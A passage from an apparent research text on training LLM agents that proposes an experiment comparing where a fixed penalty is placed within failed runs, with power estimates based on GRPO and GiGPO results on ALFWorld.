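None of the training papers described here reports an experiment that varies only which step counts as faulty while keeping the algorithm, the data and the total penalty fixed. To run one, a trainer could start several copies of an agent from the same checkpoint, give them the same tasks and the same number of attempts, and deduct the same total from every failed run. One copy would get the whole deduction at the first deviation, one at the largest value drop, one at the decisive error and one at a random step. A fifth would have the deduction spread evenly over the run.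 The random step is needed to tell whether a penalty helps because it is well placed or merely because it spares the other steps.

The experiment would need repeated training runs, since the same method can give quite different results each time. If the spread of 5.2 points that Tan and colleagues list for GRPO on ALFWorld is a standard deviation, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two definitions would require about 17 runs for each definition. With GiGPO's spread of 1.3 points, two or three runs for each would be enough.

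It would be easier to do in mathematics, where finding the value drops doesn't require restoring an environment, but the result might not carry over to agents. Error reports from tools and irreversible payments are what separate the first deviation from the point of no return in an agent's run, and a written solution has neither. ALFWorld and WebShop have tool responses, but their runs are at most 30 steps long, less than half the median length of the failed coding runs that Shen and colleagues measured.
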